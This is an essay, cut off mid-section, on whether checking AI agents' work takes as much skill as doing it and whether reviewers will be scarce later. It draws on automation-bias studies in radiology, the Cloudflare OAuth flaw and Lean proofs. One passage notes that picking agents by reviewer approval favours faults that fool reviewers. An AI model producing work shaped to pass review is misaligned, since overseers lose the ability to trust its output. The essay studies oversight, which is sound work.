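# The expertise needed to check AI agents' work, and the future supply of people who have it

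## What checking an agent's work involves, and the two claims at issue

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools like a code editor or a web browser, and delivers finished work such as a program, an analysis or a report. Before anyone relies on that work, someone has to decide whether it is correct and fit for use, which is called verification, checking or review. Much of what agents can now do is work that companies used to give to new recruits, who learned their trade by doing it. This raises the questions of who can check agents' work today and who will be able to in ten years.

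### A missing line of code

In early 2025 Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, released a software library for OAuth, a protocol that lets one application act on a user's behalf on another service without learning the user's password. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of it. Cloudflare engineers with security expertise and previous experience with the published standards reviewed every line against them.

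They missed a fault described in *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. An application that uses OAuth sends the user's browser to a login server, with an address the server should return the browser to afterwards. The server must check that address against the application's list of allowed addresses both when the user gives permission and when the application trades the resulting code for an access token. The library checked it only at the token step. On servers that automatically approve applications the user has approved before, an attacker who lured a user to a malicious page could potentially steal the user's credentials and impersonate them.

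Suppose an agent hands in the same code today and two engineers each have to approve it, one in the first year of the job and one in the tenth. The first-year engineer can run the code and see that logins succeed and ordinary tests pass. A search for the return address even turns up a comparison with the allowed list, in the token step. The fault is a missing line, so nothing on the screen points to it. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to know that an attacker can choose the return address and that the standard requires the comparison at both steps. To judge how much it matters, the reviewer must also know that many applications approve repeat requests without asking the user again.

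The engineer with ten years' experience will probably know these things if that experience included building or attacking login systems. Ten years of graphics programming would help much less. An automated test could also catch the fault, but unless that test is already in a standard suite, someone has to think of sending a foreign return address, which takes the same knowledge.

At Cloudflare, though, knowledge was not enough to prevent the mistake. The library's author wrote in the advisory that he had known the requirement and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but had then forgotten to make sure the check was in the code.

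Some faults break no published rule at all. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from March 2026 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. To save money, engineers wanted the program to drop the agent's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it drop the reasoning on every later turn too, so the agent kept working while losing track of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. The change passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The bug sat where three systems met: the program's handling of its history, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. No textbook covers that junction. A reviewer would have had to know how those particular systems behaved together. (Anthropic does not say whether a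 person or an agent wrote the change.)

Both cases became known because review had failed, so they don't show how often skilled reviewers succeed. They do show what kind of knowledge reviewers need, and that reviewers who have it can still miss problems.

### The two claims and where they come from

The skill claim is that checking an agent's work often takes about as much skill as doing it, though plenty of work is easy to check. The supply claim is that delegating entry-level work to agents will leave fewer people able to check agents' work later.

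The worry behind both is more than forty years old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator, including watching the automatic system and often taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less readily the less they use it. An experienced operator who has only been watching may therefore have lost the skill needed to take over. Classroom teaching alone can't make up for this because, in Bainbridge's account, this sort of knowledge develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

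Bainbridge gave two reasons why it is not enough for the operator to watch and call someone more senior. The senior person's skills also fade without practice, and monitoring a complex process requires knowing what correct behaviour would look like. The problem is harder, she added, if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task. The monitor then has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, and she called this an impossible task.

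Bainbridge made the supply claim in one sentence of the paper and gave no data for it. She reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This led her to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training, because ordinary work no longer provides any.

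Part of Bainbridge's case does not carry over to reviewing code or a report, because it rests on time pressure and on the finding that people can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. A code reviewer can stop, reread and run experiments, and Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her points that knowledge develops through use and that checkers need to know what correct work looks like still apply. Anthropic has since described much the same problem among its own engineers as a "paradox of supervision".

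Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, restate the problem for software. They imagine an organisation whose staff review changes while an automated service does much of the detailed checking. The service works well, so fewer changes call for unaided diagnosis, and keeping every reviewer in practice seems less urgent. Then the service goes down, or the software changes in a way the service can't analyse. Under the organisation's policy, experienced staff then review the changes themselves, and Gan and Gan ask what establishes that they still can. They define verification capacity as people's ability, on a particular task, to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker. Defining it by task and error is useful because the number of reviewers and their years in the job can stay the same while the capacity disappears.

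### The chain between the claims

The skill claim is the first step in the argument that there will be a shortage of reviewers. The full argument is that checking needs skill, people get that skill through practice, agents take over the practice, fewer people therefore acquire the skill, and nothing else replaces the missing reviewers. Every step is necessary, and each can fail while the others hold.

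Checking may need little skill when an easy and trustworthy test can settle whether the work is right. Practice on real tasks may also not be the only way to learn to check. Gan and Gan allow that simulations, independent diagnosis or designed exercises could replace routine production, and they cite a finding from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. It is less clear whether exercises can reproduce the range of cases that turn up in ordinary work. Employers may also decide to keep some entry-level work for people, even if that slows the work.

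In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether people who work with AI end up less skilled. They find early field evidence consistent with a loss of unaided skill, but also point to classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematics. They note that experiments seem to support shifting human work towards verification, but that this shift has so far barely shown up in labour-market data. AI reviewers are the obvious candidate to replace missing human reviewers, but an organisation can also delay a decision, suspend the affected service or bring in outside experts, provided they arrive in time.

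A chain like this is easy to overrate because each step sounds plausible on its own. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the whole chain would have about a 33 percent chance. The steps are surely not independent, and the numbers are only illustrative. Still, evidence for one step does little to support the conclusion if another step is weak.

### Measuring how well someone checks

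Testing a reviewer requires a set of items that the tester already knows to be faulty or sound. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, for instance to hearing a tone in noise, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index called d' ("d-prime"):

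$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts a proportion into standard-normal units. It gives the point on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies left of the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. Five percent lies left of a point about 1.64 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.05) ≈ −1.64. A reviewer who flags 50 of 100 faulty items and 5 of 100 sound ones therefore has

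$$d' = 0 - (-1.64) = 1.64$$

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains what d' measures. In review, each item arouses some suspicion. Sound items produce a bell-shaped spread of suspicion, faulty items produce the same spread shifted upwards, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is d'. Moving the threshold changes the detection and false-alarm rates but not d'. Gan and Gan calculate for the same case that if a reviewer at this level lowers the threshold and accepts a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, detection rises from 50 to 78.9 percent without any gain in skill. Catching 90 percent of faults while holding false alarms at 5 percent would take a d' of about 2.93.

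Approving everything gives a hit rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 0. Both z values are then minus infinity and their difference is undefined, so most researchers, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, take d' to be 0. This is reasonable because d' is also 0 for someone who flags items at random without reading them. Whether they flag half of the items, one in ten or one in a thousand, they will on average flag the same share of faulty items as of sound ones, and the two z values cancel. Approving everything and rejecting everything are the extremes of random flagging. A plain accuracy score would hide this inability to tell faulty items from sound ones. If 5 changes in 100 are faulty, a person who approves all of them unread is right 95 percent of the time.

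The index doesn't account for how common faults are, which determines how review feels in practice. If the reviewer with a d' of 1.64 checks a thousand changes, 50 of them faulty, they will catch about 25 faults and raise about 48 false alarms, so roughly two in three flags will be wrong.

The index isolates sensitivity only if both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers are not enough to check this. Small tests are also noisy. Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.25 for a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items, so two reviewers' scores would have to differ by around 0.7 to be told apart with the usual confidence. Many studies report only the share of errors that people caught, which does not distinguish a sharper reviewer from a more suspicious one.

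### Three reasons a reviewer misses a fault

A reviewer who approves faulty work may never have had the skill to see the fault, may have lost that skill, or may still have it but defer to the machine anyway. The approved change looks the same from outside in all three cases. The supply claim mainly concerns people who never acquire the skill, whereas much of Bainbridge's paper concerns people who lose it. Gan and Gan count future capacity as what remains of today's capacity plus what new practice and training add, so an organisation can run short through decay, a lack of new entrants, or both.

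Deference is a different problem. Researchers call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag a problem, despite other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition that distinguishes errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments, found the bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their review predates today's AI systems, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Sánchez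 treats automation bias and loss of unassisted skill as separate risks, and warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs.

If deference is the main problem, producing more skilled reviewers will not solve it. It therefore helps to know which failure an organisation has, though a single incident rarely settles that. Cloudflare's author still had the knowledge, but nobody can tell from the advisory whether he trusted Claude's code too readily or just had an ordinary lapse.

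Repeated tests can better distinguish missing skill, lost skill and deference to the machine. A low score without the machine suggests that a reviewer lacks the skill, and their earlier score shows whether they ever had it. To detect deference, Gan and Gan compare people's scores with and without the machine. In their model, independent sources of evidence add up in units of d' squared. A reviewer with an unaided d' of 1.645 contributes 2.71, and an automated checker with a d' of 2.5 contributes 6.25. The total is 8.96, so together they should have a d' of 2.99 and catch 91 percent of faults at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If they score lower, the reviewer may be deferring, both may be relying on the same clues, or the checker may be reporting only pass or fail, which leaves out part of what it detected. Including items that the machine gets wrong would help separate these explanations.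 A reviewer who catches the faults in such items when working alone, but misses comparable ones after the machine has passed them, has the skill and isn't using it.

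## Arguments about whether checking takes as much skill as doing

Researchers disagree about how much skill a reviewer needs. The everyday intuition is that checking is easier than doing, since people can tell a bad phone from a good one without being able to build either. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "easier", which can mean that checking takes less time or less skill. A radiologist may spot a colleague's mistake on a scan in two minutes, but only after ten years of training.

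### The case that checking is easier

Puzzles are the clearest examples of work that takes less skill to check than to do. A filled-in sudoku is correct if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. That makes 27 simple checks, and a child who could not solve the puzzle can do them all.

Computer scientists group such problems into a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the evidence is the filled-in grid. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems a computer can check an answer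 quickly but can't find one quickly.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, generalised the point in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He was defending a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, while people judge the results. The plan relies on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and Leike gave examples from outside computer science. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match even if they could never play in it. Companies put far less effort into assessing employees than the employees put into their jobs, and if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them should outperform the rest.

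Leike's best numbers come from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5 percent of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a blind spot. People who review for such conferences are mostly researchers who write such papers themselves, so the comparison shows that checking takes less time, but not whether it takes less skill.

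Leike also lists exceptions. Most consumers can't judge a nutritional supplement, because that takes lab equipment. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He is unsure about code that a reviewer can't safely run because it might be malicious, since rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggested having a second model point out possible bugs, since judging whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. The Cloudflare fault is a good example. Once someone points out that the library doesn't compare the return address with the allowed list at the permission step, an engineer can look and confirm it. But this helps only with faults that a person or model has reported, and the reviewer still has to decide whether any were missed.

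The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the difficulty of checking, compared with doing, depends on the task. Some tasks, like sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others, like adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

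Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but with a thorough set of test cases anyone can check it in seconds. Writing the tests still takes skill, but thousands of less skilled reviewers can then use one expert's tests.

Wei derives from this a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check's results closely match real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. If the law holds, developers will have trained agents most effectively on work that is easy to check, so the mistakes left for reviewers to find will tend to be in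 work that is hard to check.

One of Wei's examples also shows how easily people overrate a check. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, which is true of what a visitor sees. Laypeople who tried Cloudflare's library would have found that logins worked.

### The case that checking is as hard

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the argument from NP is close to circular. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence of how common such problems are. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. This is easy to do, since one line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

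People who think checking is easy reply that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. They can send back whatever they can't follow and ask for a version that obviously stops, or for a proof. This is sensible practice in code review, but a novice who does it will reject a lot of sound work. Unless the agent can restate the work in terms the novice understands, being stricter doesn't make the novice any better at telling good work from bad.

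The difficulty of checking also depends on how many of the faults a reviewer has to catch. Catching some fraud takes much less effort than committing it, but catching all of it may be impossible. A company that delegates a thousand routine reports can perhaps accept a fair chance of catching each error. In a login system, a single missed flaw may be enough to let an attacker in.

Checking gets harder still if something pushes the work towards faults that reviewers overlook. In a forum discussion of another Leike essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter pointed out that choosing strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. If a company tries five agents and keeps the one whose reports its reviewers like best, it selects partly for quality and partly for faults its reviewers don't notice, even without any bad intent.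 Leike concedes part of this, accepting that work built to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth writes that if verification is generally easy, then delegation is viable in some deep sense. He doubts that it is easy, because the ordinary goods in his house have flaws that buyers fail to notice. The reply is that noticing a hidden flaw in a refrigerator may still be easier than building a better refrigerator, so the flaw doesn't make checking harder than doing. I think both sides are right, because Wentworth is addressing whether checking is easy, while the reply addresses whether it is easier than doing.

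A company that relies on an agent's work needs to know whether its reviewers will notice flaws in it. They may miss a flaw even if checking the work is easier than doing it.

Economists have studied goods whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them since Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea of credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods* lists software among the main examples, along with repairs and medical treatment. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* explains that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, so the driver never learns that the repair was unnecessary. Bad outcomes can mislead as well, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. Similarly, a company whose sales rise after it follows an AI agent's advice may not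 be able to tell whether it needed the advice.

People nevertheless buy repairs and medical care, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) examines the conditions under which markets deter fraud. A garage that has to pay for failed repairs has a reason to do them properly. But such remedies work on sellers who know the right answer and might be tempted to cheat, whereas an AI agent may simply be wrong. A guarantee from its vendor then determines who pays for the mistake but doesn't help anyone find it. A second opinion can help find it, but only if it comes from someone able to judge the work, and the cost of that judgement is central to Catalini, Hui and Wu's economic model.

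### Whether reviewers need the skill of doing

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that doing a task well and recognising when it has been done well often take the same skill. In their example, someone who can't write a grammatical sentence also lacks the knowledge to recognise one, whoever wrote it. Across their tests of humour, grammar and logic, participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Ehrlinger et al. (2008) report that poor performers also misjudge other people's answers, which bears more directly on review.

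Kruger and Dunning's finding that low scorers overestimate themselves is weaker evidence than it looks that checking takes as much skill as doing. When test scores and self-ratings are imperfectly related, people with extreme scores will on average give less extreme self-ratings, so low scorers will tend to overestimate themselves. Kruger and Dunning reply that this effect alone would make the top quarter's errors as large as the bottom quarter's, and they weren't. But people also tend to rate themselves above average. In the humour study, the mean self-rating was the 66th percentile. If everyone had given that number, the bottom quarter would have been 54 points too high and the top quarter only about 21 points too low, even with no difference in insight between them.

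The humour study also doesn't test whether checking takes as much skill as doing, because participants only rated jokes and didn't write any, so it measured their skill at judging. The examples of football coaches and film critics suggest that people can judge a performance well without being able to perform well themselves, at least when performing requires physical or technical abilities that judging doesn't.

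Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, describes a related worry that students can't spot an error in a derivation if they never absorbed what the correct one looks like, and that they have mostly absorbed this by doing derivations themselves. On this view, reviewers compare work with a mental model they built by producing similar work. Osano doesn't claim that this is the only way to build the model. Students can also learn from worked examples, provided they explain the steps to themselves and then solve problems on their own. Osano considers it an open question whether people must learn to do the work before they can check it, or have just usually learned in that order.

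### Three tasks

Some people take a middle position. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, for example, observes that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. The same is true of the work companies give to agents.

Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list of numbers. The function is correct if its output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A computer can test this on thousands of random lists in seconds, and a reviewer who couldn't write the function can run the tests and accept the function if it passes. Most of the skill went into writing the tests. If their author had checked only for ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list would pass. If the author had forgotten to count repeats, a function that turns 3, 3, 5 into 3, 5 would pass.

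Suppose a shop asks an agent whether its December advertising campaign worked. The agent reports that sales rose from €100,000 in November to €130,000 in December and credits the campaign with a 30 percent increase. The figures are right, but the agent left out that December sales are usually 25 percent above November's. Sales would have reached €125,000 anyway, so the campaign added €5,000, or 4 percent. Redoing the sums won't reveal the omission. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a similar problem in scientific work, where code may run successfully but implement the wrong algorithm.

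The reviewer of the sales report needs to know that December is unusual. A shop manager who can't program or run a regression may see at once what a skilled programmer who has never worked in retail might miss. So the claim that checking takes as much skill as doing is only partly right here, because the reviewer needs only some of the knowledge a good analyst would have. Experiments can measure how often people notice such things, including one in which business users judged AI analyses.

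The third task is to design a system for recording orders. The agent numbers each record with a signed 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The business creates three million records a day, so the system will work until the numbers run out after about 716 days, just under two years. A reviewer who has lived through such a failure will ask how fast the records accumulate and find the problem with a single division.

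Other designs fail in ways that no calculation predicts. If billing and stock control share the same tables, the company may find two years later that it can't expand abroad without rebuilding both. To object in time, the reviewer has to foresee that the company might want to expand and that this design would get in the way. The designer needs much the same judgement, and experienced designers get it wrong too. Reviewers also learn slowly from such failures. Someone who approves one design a week will have approved about a hundred more before the first one fails, and even then they may not know whether the design was bad or the business changed in a way nobody could have expected.

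### What lowers and raises the skill needed

The sorting function has an objective test, and the test covers everything the user asked for. Osano calls this sort of check bounded, meaning that the reviewer can confirm the answer cheaply without reconstructing it. One of Osano's examples comes from linear algebra. An eigenvector of a matrix *A* is a nonzero vector *v* that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so that *Av* = λ*v* for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Suppose an agent claims that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix below with eigenvalue 3. A student who can multiply can confirm it:

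$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

But if the task was to find all the eigenvalues, the answer is incomplete, because 1 is also an eigenvalue, and the multiplication doesn't show that. A student who knows that the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 4, will see that something is missing. Even in a simple calculation, catching an omission can take more theory than confirming what is there. For unbounded checks, such as deciding whether a model suits the problem, Osano thinks reviewers need nearly all the skill needed to do the work. Often they need more, because a mistake that looks right can be harder to spot than to avoid.

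Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to remember what should be there. A checklist can help a novice notice, for example, that a sales report lacks a comparison with the same month last year. Unstated requirements are harder to list, since the person who asked for the work may not have thought of them either.

Organisations can also narrow the checking by limiting the sources a model works from. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which a model produced study materials from the course's own documents. The checker could compare each statement with those documents instead of with everything known about the subject. The checker still needed to know the subject, and this comparison won't reveal errors in the documents themselves.

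Separable parts help because a reviewer can check one at a time, perhaps dividing them among people who each know one area. This doesn't work if the parts interact. Ten components have 45 pairs that could interact, and the Claude Code bug occurred where three systems interacted. Quick feedback helps because it exposes bad work before much depends on it, and reviewers learn which of their judgements were wrong.

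Even a perfect test leaves people with the job of saying what they want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts this in a simple model. For new work that a machine can't check, human effort grows as

$$H \sim (\nu + c_v)E$$

where *E* is the size of the task, ν is how novel it is and *c*<sub>v</sub> is the cost of human checking per unit of work. Automatic checking can push *c*<sub>v</sub> towards zero, but the cost of specifying the work, ν*E*, remains. With ν at 0.2 and *c*<sub>v</sub> at 0.3, perfect checking would cut human effort by 60 percent and no more. These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula is an assumption about how work behaves, so it can't show how large the remaining cost is in practice.

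### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics offers the strongest case that checking can take less skill than doing. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a part of Lean called the kernel to check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, people can know that the conclusion holds without following the argument.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean to check what may be the longest proof in mathematics, that of the classification theorem for finite simple groups. Groups are mathematical objects that describe symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles covering roughly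 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need about 499 days to read them. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, on the project's website, that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

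The kernel's check was also stricter than human review had been. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list is complete. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Axiom proved the theorem another way.

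Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a version for "natural numbers", which looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would pass because it is false. A true statement that differs from the intended one would be more dangerous. If someone had accidentally restricted the theorem to even exponents, Lean would have accepted a proof of something much weaker than Fermat's Last Theorem.

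In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 of the 290 results with code where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily think the main theorem had been checked.

Reviewers also have to check what a proof assumes. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a project to state the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The project used an axiom that allowed any statement to be assumed without proof. That was reasonable for a project about statements, but a "proof" that relied on such an axiom would prove nothing. Lean itself can also contain mistakes, and Buzzard notes that it has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through.

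The skill needed for the remaining judgement depends on the theorem. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the final statement in Anthropic's formal proof is only a few lines long and explicitly requires positive numbers. A mathematics student who knows some Lean can check that statement, although the proof behind it runs to 13 million lines. Checking therefore does not always take as much skill as doing.

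The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. Stating it in Lean requires exact definitions of every group on the list, even though Scientific American (2015) called the theorem itself "quite simple". Buzzard puts the crucial definitions at about 5,600 lines, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups. Checking them takes knowledge of group theory, though far less than the proof did.

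Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof of it could pass. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to let in extra groups, because every finite simple group would still be on the list. Independent work can help rule that out. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds eight of the families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proves that they are simple and have the right sizes. Proofs that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups would leave much less for a person to check by eye.

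Most work that agents do doesn't start from a formal statement. Programmers can prove properties of software in a similar way, but they first have to write down exactly what the program should do, which often takes about as much work as writing the program. For Cloudflare's library, the published standard would have supplied the missing requirement, but someone would still have had to remember to include it. Nobody could write a specification for the sales report without already knowing what an analyst should take into account.

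## Experiments on who catches wrong AI output

Experimenters can test whether checking AI output takes skill by showing the same output to people with different amounts of experience and recording who notices the errors, which the experimenters have usually planted. In the best designs, the same people also judge the items without the AI's output, which helps show whether they missed errors because they lacked the skill or because they deferred to the AI.

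Most of the experiments that compare people with different levels of experience have studied doctors. Their training has clear stages, and researchers can usually establish what a medical image shows. But the results may not carry over to checking agents' work, because an AI system that suggests a diagnosis for one image is much simpler than an agent that delivers a finished program, and a radiologist can check the suggestion in minutes.

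### Wrong suggestions about medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. With right suggestions, inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3 percent and very experienced ones 82.3 percent. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the figures were 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent.

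Moderately experienced radiologists did only five points better than inexperienced ones here, which suggests that a few years in the job may not be enough. Moderate experience did help when the suggested grade was too high. On a measure of how far radiologists followed those suggestions, the inexperienced averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have graded those 12 mammograms without one. Some of the images may have been hard to grade anyway.

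Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists check 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst). Each radiologist, three at each level of experience, read the same scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI, a commercial program, marked suspected aneurysms, and on ten of the scans at least one mark was wrong.

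Without the program, the three groups did about equally well on the 30 spots it had wrongly marked. The least experienced, who had at most a year in brain imaging, rated 19 of them as certainly not an aneurysm, the moderately experienced 18, and the very experienced 19. When they could see the program's marks, the least experienced dismissed only 7 with certainty and the moderately experienced 14, while the very experienced still dismissed 19. The least experienced also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the spots, up from 9 without the program.

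So the juniors could judge these spots as well as their seniors, but they deferred to the program. This is automation bias, and training them to recognise aneurysms better might not have prevented it. They did lack skill at finding real aneurysms. Reading alone, they found 69 percent, against 94 percent for the very experienced readers, but with the program they found all of them.

A hospital might accept a few unnecessary scans in exchange for that. But Kim and colleagues chose the scans to include the program's false alarms and did not set out to test what happens when it misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed the program rarely missed one and worried little about misses. Faults such as the missing line in Cloudflare's library are closer to missed aneurysms than to false alarms, since nothing on the screen draws attention to them. The study also had three readers at each level,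 so one unusually trusting trainee could have produced much of the difference.

Two of the radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up on a spot the program had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of possible legal trouble. Someone who approves an agent's work may face similar pressure, so a reviewer's actions may not reflect what they noticed.

A larger study had weaker data per person. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Participants looked for fractures in arms and hands, first using the images alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

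When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0 to 49.4 percent, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6 to 64.3 percent. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's verdict more often than radiographers did, 32.7 percent of the time compared with 19.3 percent. When the AI was right, both groups' accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points.

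This fits the mammography result, but the evidence is weak. After seeing a wrong verdict, the students made 53 decisions and the radiographers 39. A percentage from 53 decisions has a standard error of about 7 points, which is nearly as large as the students' drop. Rainey and colleagues averaged over examinations. Counting individual decisions instead gives drops of 6.4 and 4.1 points, which are much closer together. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. The viewing conditions also differed from a hospital's, since 43 percent of participants used a mobile phone.

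The largest gap was in autism diagnosis. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians four children's records each. For two of the four, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of the cases right, while those who had finished training got 66.67 percent right. When the suggestion was right, the trainees scored 68.75 percent and the trained clinicians 56.25 percent.

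The trainees' zero is based on only a handful of decisions. The clinicians made 42 decisions with the software. Scores of 68.75 and 56.25 percent equal 11/16 and 9/16, so at least 32 of those decisions came with correct suggestions. That leaves at most ten with wrong suggestions across both groups.

### When experts overrule a correct AI

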